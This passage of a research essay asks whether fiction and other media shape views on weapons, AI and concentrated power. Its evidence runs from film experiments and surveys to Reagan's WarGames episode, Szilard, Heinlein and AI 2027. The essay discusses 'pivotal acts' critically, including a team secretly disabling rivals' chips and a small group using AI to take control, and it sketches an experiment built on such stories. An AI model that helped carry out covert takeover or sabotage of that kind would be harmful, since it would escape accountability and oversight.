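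Some of the other results fit that possibility. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* agreed more than the comparison group that democracy needs political opposition and that nobody can be sure an opinion is right unless others are free to argue against it (81 out of 100, against 77). They trusted politicians no less. The difference on open debate was small, and Jones and Paris tested several outcomes, so it could be due to chance. But we would expect it more from people who read such stories as warnings against unaccountable power than from people who have learned to want that power.

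According to The Critical Flame's essay, dystopian fiction usually celebrates "dramatic and often violent rebellion by a courageous few". Like these rebels, the few who would carry out a pivotal act would be breaking the law, acting in secret and expecting to be forgiven later. The experiments are evidence that stories can encourage pivotal acts if readers learn from Katniss that rules stop mattering when enough is at stake, but they suggest the opposite if readers mainly learn to hate tyrants. Jones and Paris asked only about unjust governments, so their results are compatible with both interpretations.

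The story's influence was also fairly narrow. Katniss is brave, capable and a skilled archer, but people who had watched her were no more likely than the comparison group to support women as leaders or in combat. In the university lab, they were less supportive of women in combat. This fits Rahmani and colleagues' impression that stories mostly change views about the issue in the plot. A novel about overthrowing a tyrant may therefore have little effect on views about AI companies, unless readers already think of those companies as tyrants or rebels.

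### Killer robots

Fully autonomous weapons would choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. Campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots". Critics of the campaign complain that the name frightens the public by reminding people of films like *The Terminator*. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who also interviewed leading campaigners for her paper *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, tested this complaint with a survey.

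Carpenter described the results of her survey on the blog Duck of Minerva. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines make targeting decisions. Half of them read questions in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". In a question about banning the weapons, half read the phrase "killer robots" and half read "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are scary.

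With 500 people in each group, a survey like this can easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Two opposite effects might also have cancelled out. One reader of the blog thought the name could make the issue seem silly rather than frightening, and Carpenter replied that she had partly wanted to test this. A two-word label is also very different from a film. The test shows that it's hard to frighten people about autonomous weapons just by mentioning robots, perhaps because they are already frightened.

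Kevin Young and Carpenter published another test in 2018, which they summarise in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The label again made no difference to their opinions, and neither did thinking about the films first.

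People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when the questions about films came first. Only the most devoted fans showed this pattern, and there were too few of them to affect the average for the whole sample.

The AI safety community is much more like the fans than like the general public, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that science fiction has no influence on AI researchers. But the evidence about fans is weaker than the evidence about everyone else. Young and Carpenter didn't choose who watched the films, and people who dislike the idea of robot soldiers may also enjoy films in which robot soldiers are the villains. The researchers did randomize the order of the questions, so there is better evidence that reminding fans of the films changed their answers. Still, looking for an effect in several subgroups after finding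 none overall makes a chance finding more likely, so it would be good to see the experiment repeated.

If the effect on fans is real, it made them more cautious. They had seen machines with the power to kill and didn't want people to build them. An AI researcher who reacted similarly would probably oppose giving military AI to a government that wanted a decisive strategic advantage. But the same researcher might favour melting the GPUs, since that would also stop people from building the machines. So someone's opposition to a dangerous technology is weak evidence of whether they think a single actor should suppress it.

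Presenting frightening weapons as necessary may increase support for them. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz replied to Carpenter with his own research. He agreed that most people oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but found that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. He defined "necessary" in several ways and noted that political scientists have seen similar effects for decades.

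The case for a pivotal act also appeals to necessity, since it assumes that somebody else will otherwise destroy the world. If the public objects less to autonomous weapons when they seem necessary, researchers may object less to a pivotal act for the same reason. An essay can make the act seem necessary just as well as a novel can, which supports the people who credit argument rather than fiction. But novelists can do it more easily, because they decide how close the rival is. In *Life 3.0*, the Omegas hurry because Tegmark has given them a less idealistic competitor to worry about.

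### A helpful robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films. *Robot & Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who makes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a comedy about journalists who interview a man with a time machine. The final sample was small, with 29 students in the robot group and 27 in the other. The two groups found their films about equally absorbing.

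Afterwards the students answered questions on five-point scales about robots that help elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots might do, by a full point on the scale. About 16 days later the difference was still 0.97 points. The effect is large and barely faded, but it isn't very surprising that people can name some chores robots do after watching a 90-minute film in which a robot does housework.

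The film had no detectable effect on whether students would want to use such a robot. The average difference was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 two weeks later, and either could easily be due to chance. Because there were so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a small drop to a rise of more than half a point.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film influenced intentions indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. The estimated indirect effect was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.70). But the experiment randomized only the film. Students who already liked robots may have been more willing to say both that the robots suited them and that they would use one, which would produce the same correlations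 even if neither answer influenced the other.

They also suggest that the overall effect was so small because a clearer idea of a new technology can put people off as well as attract them. This seems right, and it may be the most useful result for thinking about AI researchers. A story can give someone a vivid and lasting idea of what a technology could do without making them want it. Altman, for example, could describe the plan to melt everyone's GPUs and call it terrible. A novel about a small team that takes over the world might likewise make takeover easier to imagine, and therefore more likely to come up in discussions of strategy, even if most readers opposed it.

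*Robot & Frank* is set in a near future much like the present, whereas HPMOR is set in a world with wizards. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp and others (2014) in which people used facts from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used facts from more ordinary stories. So a fantasy setting probably gives readers partial protection. It may protect them more from an odd claim about history than from a general impression that committees are useless, because that impression would be just as easy to believe with or without magic.

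### Surveys of science fiction fans

Surveys can cover years of viewing, though selection effects make them hard to interpret. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered an online survey about two hypothetical technologies, uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both. The survey measured viewing on a four-step scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for transforming planets, on a scale from 0 to 4. Overall film and television viewing had no significant association with support.

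People who followed science and technology news were also more supportive, by 0.42 points per step for uploading and 0.41 for transforming planets. After allowing for how much people varied in each habit, news was about as closely linked as fiction to support for uploading, and more closely to support for transforming planets. News was also linked to thinking that both technologies were likely. There is as much reason to credit the news with these opinions as to credit films, and a general enthusiasm for technology could explain people's interest in both.

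*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a national survey in which people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI. Science fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's survey were more opposed to autonomous weapons. These results are compatible if fans like technology but dislike war, or if their views reflect the films, which usually portray robot friends more sympathetically than robot soldiers. Either way, "science fiction" is too broad a category to predict what its fans will think about power. A survey that grouped *Dune*, the Culture novels and *Friendship is Optimal* together would have the same problem.

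*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within another national survey. People who read a description of AI as social progress were more supportive of AI than people who read one that compared it to Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures, such as a virtual assistant or a menacing AI from a film. The survey asked for opinions about developing, funding and banning AI, which are much closer to real policy than opinions about a jewel thief's robot. But a short description isn't a story with characters, and people who support a ban may still disagree about who should enforce it.

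### A story in which taking control works

None of these experiments used a story in which a well-meaning group takes control and succeeds. *The Hunger Games* clips show a revolt against a cruel government, the weapons surveys didn't include a story, and Frank's robot has no political ambitions. But the view that stories taught researchers to think of taking control depends mostly on plots in which the right people win and use their power kindly.

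A direct test could give three groups of readers different versions of one short story. In every version, a company's safety team has a powerful AI that does what they ask, and another company is about to build a dangerous one. In the first, the team secretly disables every rival's chips, and ten years later the world is peaceful and free. In the second, the team does the same for the same reasons, but ten years later it is running a dictatorship. In the third, the team goes to governments instead, and the governments agree on a treaty in time. A fourth group could read an essay that argues for disabling the chips, and a fifth could read an unrelated story.

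Comparing the peaceful version with the dictatorship would show whether a happy ending makes people approve of taking control. Comparing the peaceful version with the essay would show whether the story adds anything to the argument. The treaty version would test whether readers expect a few people to decide everything partly because they so rarely read about a treaty that works, as the table of plots suggested they might.

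The questions afterwards would have to distinguish approval of drastic action from approval of one's own side. Researchers could ask some people whether an American company should disable its rivals' chips, and others whether a Chinese company should. If the peaceful story made American readers more approving of only the American company, they would have learned to trust their own side with power, whereas if they approved more of both, they would have become more tolerant of drastic action whoever takes it. Researchers should also ask how long the company should keep its power and who should be able to take it away, since someone could approve of melting the GPUs but want the company to hand over control the next day.

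Existing fiction could provide a rougher test. The opening of *Life 3.0* is short, shows a takeover that goes well and contains no serious argument against it. *AI 2027* has two endings that follow the same beginning, so researchers could randomly assign readers to one or the other, but the endings differ in too many ways. Nearly everyone dies in one of them, and people who had just read it would probably support almost anything that might prevent that outcome, including giving a small committee far too much power.

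Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions would require about 400 readers per version, or 2,000 for five versions. An ordinary online survey could recruit that many members of the public, but not that many AI safety researchers. Students who had just applied for their first course on AI safety might be the best group to study next. They would resemble future researchers more than the general public does, and most would not yet have spent years arguing about pivotal acts.

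## Stories and the people who make weapons policy

Officials and professional campaigners rarely take part in experiments on stories, so the evidence about them comes from interviews, memoirs and archives. In some ways they resemble AI strategists more than the students in experiments do, because they know their subject, argue about it for years and sometimes have to act. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether a story changed what they did. To judge a film's effect on Ronald Reagan, for example, we have to guess from dates and documents what he would have done if he hadn't seen it.

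### Campaigners against autonomous weapons

Critics of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons often blame *The Terminator* for it. For her 2016 study, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed the campaign's main events. She concluded that fiction hadn't caused the campaigners' views in the way commentators assumed, though it had helped hostile groups talk to each other.

She had already told much of the history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). In 2008 Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, told reporters that he saw no way for autonomous robots to tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. He co-founded a network of scientists and philosophers that raised the issue formally in 2009. Its mission statement doesn't mention science fiction. The first charity to call for a ban, Article 36, specialised in weapons law, and compared the robots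 to existing weapons that go off when they sense a target.

If anything, fiction seems to have delayed the campaign. Journalists were already comparing military robots to the Terminator in 2007. When Sharkey's network asked disarmament groups for help, they declined because they expected people to dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. The groups didn't launch their campaign until April 2013.

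Once they had started, the campaigners adopted the name "killer robots", partly because they couldn't escape the comparison with science fiction. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Marc Garlasco, one of the campaigners, said that science fiction would be "the elephant in the room" if they didn't mention it, so it was better to mention it and then move on to the real world. In this way, a film everybody knows can help people who disagree talk to each other.

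At a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, the only speakers who brought up *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* in the formal debate were defenders of the weapons, who wanted to make the campaigners look hysterical.

Carpenter's evidence shows how campaigners used fiction more clearly than it shows what first worried them. Their critics accuse them of believing films, so they have an obvious reason not to credit one, just as Alexander's MIT students mention their advisor in public. But the campaigners' main argument doesn't come from *The Terminator*. Sharkey feared that robots would kill civilians by mistake, but the film's robots kill them on purpose.

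A survey from May 2013 suggests that the public didn't get its views from the film either. Neither having seen *The Terminator* nor being asked about it first made a significant difference to people's support for the weapons, though the 2018 survey did find a difference among devoted fans. Most opponents gave moral reasons, one of which was that somebody could use the machines tyrannically. So some people were already worried about concentrated power, apparently without much influence from films.

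### Tom Clancy and synthetic experience

In *Synthetic experiences*, Daniel and Musgrave (2017) attribute more influence to fiction. They argue that people process a story as if they were witnessing its events, even when those events are impossible. This "synthetic experience" can change or reinforce people's beliefs, or displace knowledge from other sources. They expect this to happen to leaders as well as to everyone else, and their main example is the thriller writer Tom Clancy. In *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018), the editor of the journal that published the paper writes that fictional narratives mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out.

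Reagan was a fan of Clancy's, and in October 1986, just after a summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, he telephoned Margaret Thatcher and recommended Clancy's new novel *Red Storm Rising*, in which the Soviet Union runs short of oil and invades West Germany. According to the British record of the call, he thought it gave an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy. This is a striking example of treating fiction as evidence, because Reagan had the CIA to tell him about Soviet strategy. But he had distrusted the Soviet Union for decades, so the novel may only have given him a clearer picture of what he already believed. The summit was also over by then, and the call isn't evidence that the novel changed a decision.

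Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism in the White House, is a better example. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a pilot crashing an airliner into the US Capitol. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of such dangers more to Clancy's novels than to warnings from the intelligence agencies. He was an expert naming fiction as the source of a particular belief, and the belief was correct. He may have exaggerated a little, since he was speaking after the attacks and was also criticizing the agencies.

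Daniel and Musgrave describe their cases as showing that the theory is plausible, which seems right. A stronger test would compare officials who read Clancy with similar officials who didn't. If the theory holds, it strengthens Underwood's point that people draw on films for events they have never lived through.

### A weapon to end all war

The cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin argues in *War Stars* (1988) that for decades before Hiroshima, American writers told stories in which American inventors build a weapon so terrible that it ends war. In his view, these stories prepared the country's leaders to see the atomic bomb as such a weapon.

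Some of the stories resemble current worries about AI companies. In Frank Stockton's *The Great War Syndicate* (1889), a group of rich businessmen takes over the United States' war with Britain under a government contract. The group's new weapon is so powerful that Britain gives in after a few demonstrations. The United States and Britain then share control of the weapon, and nobody else dares to fight. In Jack London's "The Unparalleled Invasion" (*McClure's Magazine*, 1910), Western countries use an American scientist's plan for germ warfare to exterminate the Chinese, and London describes the result as a golden age.

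Franklin points out that Harry Truman, who approved the use of the atomic bomb, read *McClure's* as a young man. He may therefore have read London's story, but that is weak evidence that any story affected what he did 35 years later. By the time Truman became president in April 1945, the bomb was nearly ready, the government had spent about two billion dollars on it and his advisers expected to use it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference".

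Franklin's claim is mostly about a whole culture, though, not one president. Perhaps Americans built the bomb and hoped it would bring peace because they had heard the story so often. But Britain began serious work on a bomb before the United States did, and its scientists were mainly afraid that Germany would get one first. People in that position would probably have wanted the weapon whatever they had read. Franklin's argument is more convincing about why Americans later expected a monopoly on the weapon to be safe in their hands.

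Robert Heinlein's story "Solution Unsatisfactory", published in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in May 1941, is probably the early story that comes closest to depicting a pivotal act. An American project led by Clyde Manning, a congressman and army officer, produces a radioactive dust that kills everyone it lands on. Britain drops it on Berlin and the war ends. Manning then realises that any industrial country could make the dust, that there is no defence against it, and that somebody will soon use it on America.

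The United States therefore orders every other country to disarm. The Soviet Union's successor has also developed the dust, and the two countries fight a short, dreadful war, which America wins. Manning sets up an international patrol that has the only aircraft and the only dust, and no patrolman is allowed to guard his own country. When a new president tries to turn the patrol into a tool of American power, Manning uses it to take over and ends the story as dictator of the world. He is a decent man who doesn't want the job, but he has a weak heart, and nobody knows who will succeed him.

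Heinlein's premises in "Solution Unsatisfactory" are much the same as Yudkowsky's in *AGI Ruin*, but Heinlein follows the plan further than most people who discuss pivotal acts and asks who commands the patrol ten years later. His editor, John W. Campbell, chose the story's title, which is a fair summary of Heinlein's answer.

The resemblance doesn't mean that anyone got the argument from Heinlein. In the same month, a committee of American scientists under the physicist Arthur Compton listed scattering radioactive material over enemy territory as a possible use of nuclear fission. Campbell and the committee had access to the same published physics, so neither needed the other to arrive at the idea. Russell also based his argument, a few years later, on the weapon itself rather than on a story.

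### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he is playing a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, says the film directly influenced American policy. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, and the Reagan Library's list of his film screenings confirms the date. The following Wednesday, in a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

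The surviving paperwork makes the film look less important, though it doesn't rule out the film's influence. The CIA's copy of the White House's draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) has a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, a member of the National Security Council's staff had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. Neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film. The official who filled in the sheet was mainly worried that the White House would issue another policy without consulting his agency.

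He did note, however, that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old directive. Reagan's question could explain that change, but so could the spread of computers. The White House's final *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) gives the second reason, beginning with "recent advances in microelectronics technology". The film probably changed the timing of the policy and perhaps its scope. Someone would have had to update the 1977 directive eventually, but Reagan's repeated talk of hackers could have made it happen sooner.

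Vessey could answer within a week because a few specialists had been worried for more than a decade before the film. One of them, the RAND Corporation engineer Willis Ware, had written about the danger in 1967 and had helped design software for the military computer in the film. When the screenwriters asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. So an expert's warning reached the president through a film after failing to reach him through official channels. One of the screenwriters recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he knew the Reagans through his parents and arranged the screening himself.

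The film helped lead to Reagan's directive, which put the National Security Agency, an agency that spies on foreign communications, in charge of securing the whole country's computers, including private ones. This had little to do with the film's message, which one of the screenwriters sums up as keeping humans in the loop when nuclear weapons are involved. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman, objected to giving a secretive agency so much power at home, and got Congress to pass a law that overrode the directive.

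Congressional committees also watched clips of the film while they were considering the first federal laws against hacking, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer who contributed to the oral history. The clips may have won some votes, but it's hard to tell, because politicians like to show clips that support what they have already decided.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only film he knew of that had affected Reagan's thinking as president. But in the oral history he says that Reagan watched films for fun and had formed his opinions on nuclear weapons long before. Both can be true if the film made Reagan think about a new danger without changing his opinions on nuclear weapons.

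### Missile defence

In March 1983, a few months before he saw *WarGames*, Reagan called for a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. According to History Today's *Ronald Reagan and Star Wars*, Michael Rogin's book *Ronald Reagan, the Movie* traces the idea to *Murder in the Air*, a 1940 film in which Reagan plays a secret agent protecting a ray that disables enemy aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* mentions another "oft-told" tale, that Reagan got the idea from Alfred Hitchcock's *Torn Curtain*, and Bankston says that some people credit the giant domes in Edgar Rice Burroughs's Mars novels.

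These stories can't all be the main source. Reagan had seen hundreds of films and grown up on science fiction, so someone looking for a fictional precedent could probably find one for almost any weapon he proposed.

The Strategic Defense Initiative also has more ordinary explanations. In 1967, as governor of California, Reagan visited the physicist Edward Teller's laboratory, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018) dates his interest in missile defence to that visit. The lobby group High Frontier later made two presentations to him in the White House. Bateman's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan’s Strategic Defense Initiative* (2023) places the programme in a military competition in space that was already growing in the 1970s, and doesn't mention a film. President Ford had approved a new anti-satellite weapon in his last two days in office.

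There is little reason, then, to think that *Murder in the Air* changed the decision or its timing. But fiction clearly changed what people called the programme, because critics nicknamed it "Star Wars" and the name stuck.

The Soviet response to Reagan's missile shield is more useful for thinking about a decisive strategic advantage than the search for a film that inspired it. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of wanting to be able to strike first, since a country with a perfect shield could attack without fear of retaliation. At Reykjavik, Reagan promised Gorbachev that America would share the results of its research. Gorbachev doubted it, since the Americans wouldn't even share their technology for milk factories. Reagan may have been completely sincere. An AI company that promised to share its power after disabling its rivals would have the same trouble being believed.

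Reagan was also fond of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a 1951 film in which an alien visitor tells humanity to give up its wars. Harms writes that Reagan repeatedly told Gorbachev and his own national security adviser, Colin Powell, that an alien invasion would bring the United States and the Soviet Union together. Reagan made a similar remark to the United Nations in 1987. In the film, the aliens have kept the peace by giving robots irrevocable power to destroy any aggressor, a clear example of a singleton. Reagan seems to have ignored the robots and remembered that a common enemy unites people, which gave him a way to express a hope he already had.

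### Szilard, Hancock and their expert novelists

Leo Szilard's case is the best evidence that a novel changed a decision about a weapon. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined "atomic bombs" that destroy the world's great cities. Szilard said the book made "a very great impression" on him but that he regarded it only as fiction. The next year, the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power annoyed him, and he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible.

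Wells's novel influenced what Szilard did with the idea of a chain reaction. Popular versions of the story also credit Wells with the idea itself, but he can't have supplied the physics, because the chain reaction depends on neutrons, which nobody had discovered when he was writing. Szilard patented the chain reaction, then assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what publication would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells." He may have simplified his motives in hindsight, but there is also earlier written evidence of his interest in the novel. In March 1934 he sent some pages of it to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and told him that the writers' forecasts might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

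Wells's novel also describes a strategy for controlling atomic weapons. After the atomic war, the surviving leaders form a world government and take control of all the material for making bombs. One king secretly keeps some back to rule the world, and the government's forces kill him. Szilard campaigned for international control of atomic weapons after 1945, so this part of the novel may have influenced him too. But many physicists supported international control, and it was official American policy in 1946. His decision about the patent is stronger evidence of the novel's influence, because few other scientists at the time saw any need for secrecy, and Szilard himself explained why he did.

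The claim about Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the Covid pandemic, is weaker. A reader of Harms's essay writes that Hancock ordered 100 million doses of vaccine instead of 30 million because of *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly virus. Hancock told LBC radio in February 2021 that the film had made him expect a fierce struggle over who would get the vaccine first, but that it wasn't his main source of advice. Britain has more than 50 million adults and each needed two doses, so anyone planning to vaccinate them all would have ordered about 100 million. The film may have made Hancock more insistent, which could have affected the size or timing of the order, but the evidence is mostly his own flattering account of a decision that turned out well.

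Experts helped shape the story in all three of the more plausible cases. Ware advised the writers of *WarGames*, Wells took his science from the chemist Frederick Soddy's book on radium, and the virologist Ian Lipkin worked on *Contagion* partly to alert people to the danger. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "the WarGames Effect". Through such a story, a president or a physicist hears a warning that specialists already believe. To give AI researchers their strategy, a novel would instead have to teach specialists something they didn't know.

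### AI in the White House

A film may also have influenced American AI policy a little. In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that every major government wants to control, and the hero wants to destroy it because he thinks nobody should have that power. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

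That October, Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. He had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May, before the film came out, so work on the policy was already under way. The order also doesn't follow the film's moral, since it neither destroyed the technology nor tried to stop governments from controlling it. At most, the film made Biden more eager to sign the order.

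*AI 2027* is a closer test, because its authors meant it as a forecast and hoped people in power would read it. Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read it, as he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said he hoped the Pope would provide moral leadership on the technology, since he didn't think the American government was well equipped to do so.

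In February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI wouldn't be won "by hand-wringing about safety". His answer to Douthat was more uncertain, which might be a small effect of reading the scenario. But the questions were different, and politicians speak differently at a summit than in a long interview. In the scenario's ending where nearly everyone dies, the committee carries on because it shares his worry about China. Vance either didn't take that as a warning or thought losing to China would be just as bad.

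No public evidence connects Vance's reading of *AI 2027* to a particular decision. The administration moved towards policing developers only in 2026, and the simpler explanation is that AI had advanced a great deal by then and there had been several alarming incidents. Memos and meeting notes may contain better evidence, but such records can take decades to become public. The CIA released the routing sheet about Reagan's computer directive in 2007, 24 years after an official filled it in. If records of what Vance's staff did about *AI 2027* take as long, they will be released in about 2049.

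## How a subculture comes to share a picture of the future

A story that changes few readers' minds can still influence a group if its members keep using it as an example. Someone who has never read HPMOR may pick up some of its assumptions from friends who quote it. Comparing readers with non-readers would miss this, because the book would have influenced both. Sociologists look for this kind of influence by watching what people say and do together, so they tend to learn more about how ideas spread than about what any one person believes.

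### Fantasy gamers and their private culture

In the late 1970s the sociologist Gary Alan Fine played *Dungeons & Dragons* and similar games with groups in Minnesota, taking notes and interviewing players. He published the results in *Shared Fantasy* (1983). As each group invented an imaginary world, it also built up its own jokes, habits and stories. Fine calls this an "idioculture", meaning whatever the members of a small group all know and can mention without explaining.

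Fine had developed the idea while studying boys' baseball teams. He thought a joke or phrase enters a group's culture when it meets five conditions: someone in the group already knows the material it draws on, members feel free to say it in front of one another, it is of some use to them, it fits the group's status hierarchy, and some event prompts it.

"Melt the GPUs" seems to meet all five conditions. AI researchers knew what GPUs were, and the phrase is short and slightly funny, so people could say it at parties. It saved them from describing a pivotal act at length, it came from a senior figure, and the publication of Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo gave people an occasion to use it. None of the conditions requires anyone to think melting GPUs is a good plan, so a researcher could use the phrase for years while opposing the idea, just as Fine's players could talk all evening about wizards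 they didn't believe in.

A familiar example can still narrow a discussion. A newcomer who asks what a pivotal act is will probably hear first about an attack on other people's chips, and may never hear the example of copying human researchers.

Novels supply shared examples too, though not everyone knows them. The LessWrong member who compared the community to Voldemort's silent followers, in *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, retold the graveyard scene before drawing a lesson from it. People can also share a reference but have different plans. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the suspect in the April 2026 attack on Altman's house had reportedly posted as "Butlerian Jihadist" in the public chat of PauseAI, an activist group. (PauseAI condemned the attack.) The name comes from the crusade against thinking machines in *Dune*, a book Harms also loved.

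Occasionally a small group takes fiction much more seriously. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay based on interviews, describes a group called Black Lotus that built a system of metaphysics from *Mage: The Ascension*, a role-playing game about people who change reality through belief. But the essay puts some of the blame for such groups on non-fiction, arguing that Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking implicitly promise readers a place in "the small elite shaping not only society but the entire future of humanity". Several interviewees thought his essays contained the raw material for a cult, though he has shown little interest in running one. Asterisk chose these groups because they had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how most of the community thinks about power.

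### Inventions that always work on screen

David Kirby, who named "the WarGames Effect", has also studied how films make technologies seem ready before anyone has built them. He calls an invention in a film a "diegetic prototype", meaning a prototype that exists inside the story. It works every time and the plot gives people a reason to need it, whereas real prototypes break down, cost too much or have no obvious use.

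One of his examples is *Minority Report* (2002), in which a detective sorts through computer images by waving his gloved hands. John Underkoffler, an engineer from MIT who advised the film-makers, designed the gestures as carefully as he would have for a real product. Companies then asked him whether the system was real, and he co-founded a business to build it. He had already been working on similar systems before the film, but it gave other people confidence in the idea.

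The most important prototype in the AI safety community's stories may be an arrangement of power rather than any of their many gadgets. In both *Life 3.0* and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small group gains overwhelming power and life gets better. By Kirby's reasoning, scenes like these could make readers more confident that a small team would handle such power well. But nobody can try out a world government the way Underkoffler's customers could put on the gloves and find out whether their arms got tired. Any assessment of Kirby's successes also has to account for the many screen inventions, such as teleporters, that engineers never managed to build.

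### When a vision counts as an imaginary

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The two countries had access to much the same physics, but Jasanoff and Kim argued that Americans pictured a state that kept a dangerous technology contained, while South Koreans pictured atomic energy as a way to develop the nation.

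At first the term applied only to nations. As Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne explain in *Shaping the future*, Jasanoff gave it a broader definition in 2015, as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. A vision therefore has to meet several conditions:

- Many people hold it, not just one visionary.
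- Organisations have built it into their budgets, jobs or rules.
- People act it out in public, for example in speeches, laws or demonstrations.
- Those who hold it want it to come true, and think that science and technology can bring it about.

The Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* adds that an individual can't have a sociotechnical imaginary. A persuasive person's vision becomes one only if other people adopt it and start working to make it real. Companies and expert bodies can have imaginaries, as nations can. But the program's *Imagination in Science and Technology* instead uses the word "technoscientific" for the visions that scientists and engineers share about the purpose of their own work.

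The idea that one company should use AI to take control doesn't meet these conditions very well. Yudkowsky disowned his best-known example of it, Critch and others argued against it, and Altman called it terrible when he listed it among his three endgames. No AI company is known to have made it official policy.

Many people in the community share a broader picture. They expect superintelligence to settle the future within a few years, and think that those who prepare for it can help it go well. Funders, research institutes, fellowships and job boards support this picture. It doesn't specify who should be in charge, so someone can hold it and favour a company, a coalition of democracies or an international agency. But it makes that question seem urgent, because whoever is in charge during those few years might stay in charge.

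Fiction could help spread a picture like this because novelists usually describe a technology together with the society that uses it. Sheila Jasanoff complains that non-fiction often treats the two separately, according to a 2017 British Society for Literature and Science review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, which she edited with Sang-Hyun Kim.

### What researchers found when they studied the community

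The information scientist Shazeda Ahmed began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving it large sums that later turned out to be stolen. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had known about the community since graduate school at Berkeley and that she wanted to see what a small, close-knit group would do with so much money.

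She and four colleagues studied how members recruit people and produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a typical member as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company, then reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Recruitment and research therefore support each other. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, repeats their warning that a community so reliant on trust and reputation could end up with everyone thinking alike.

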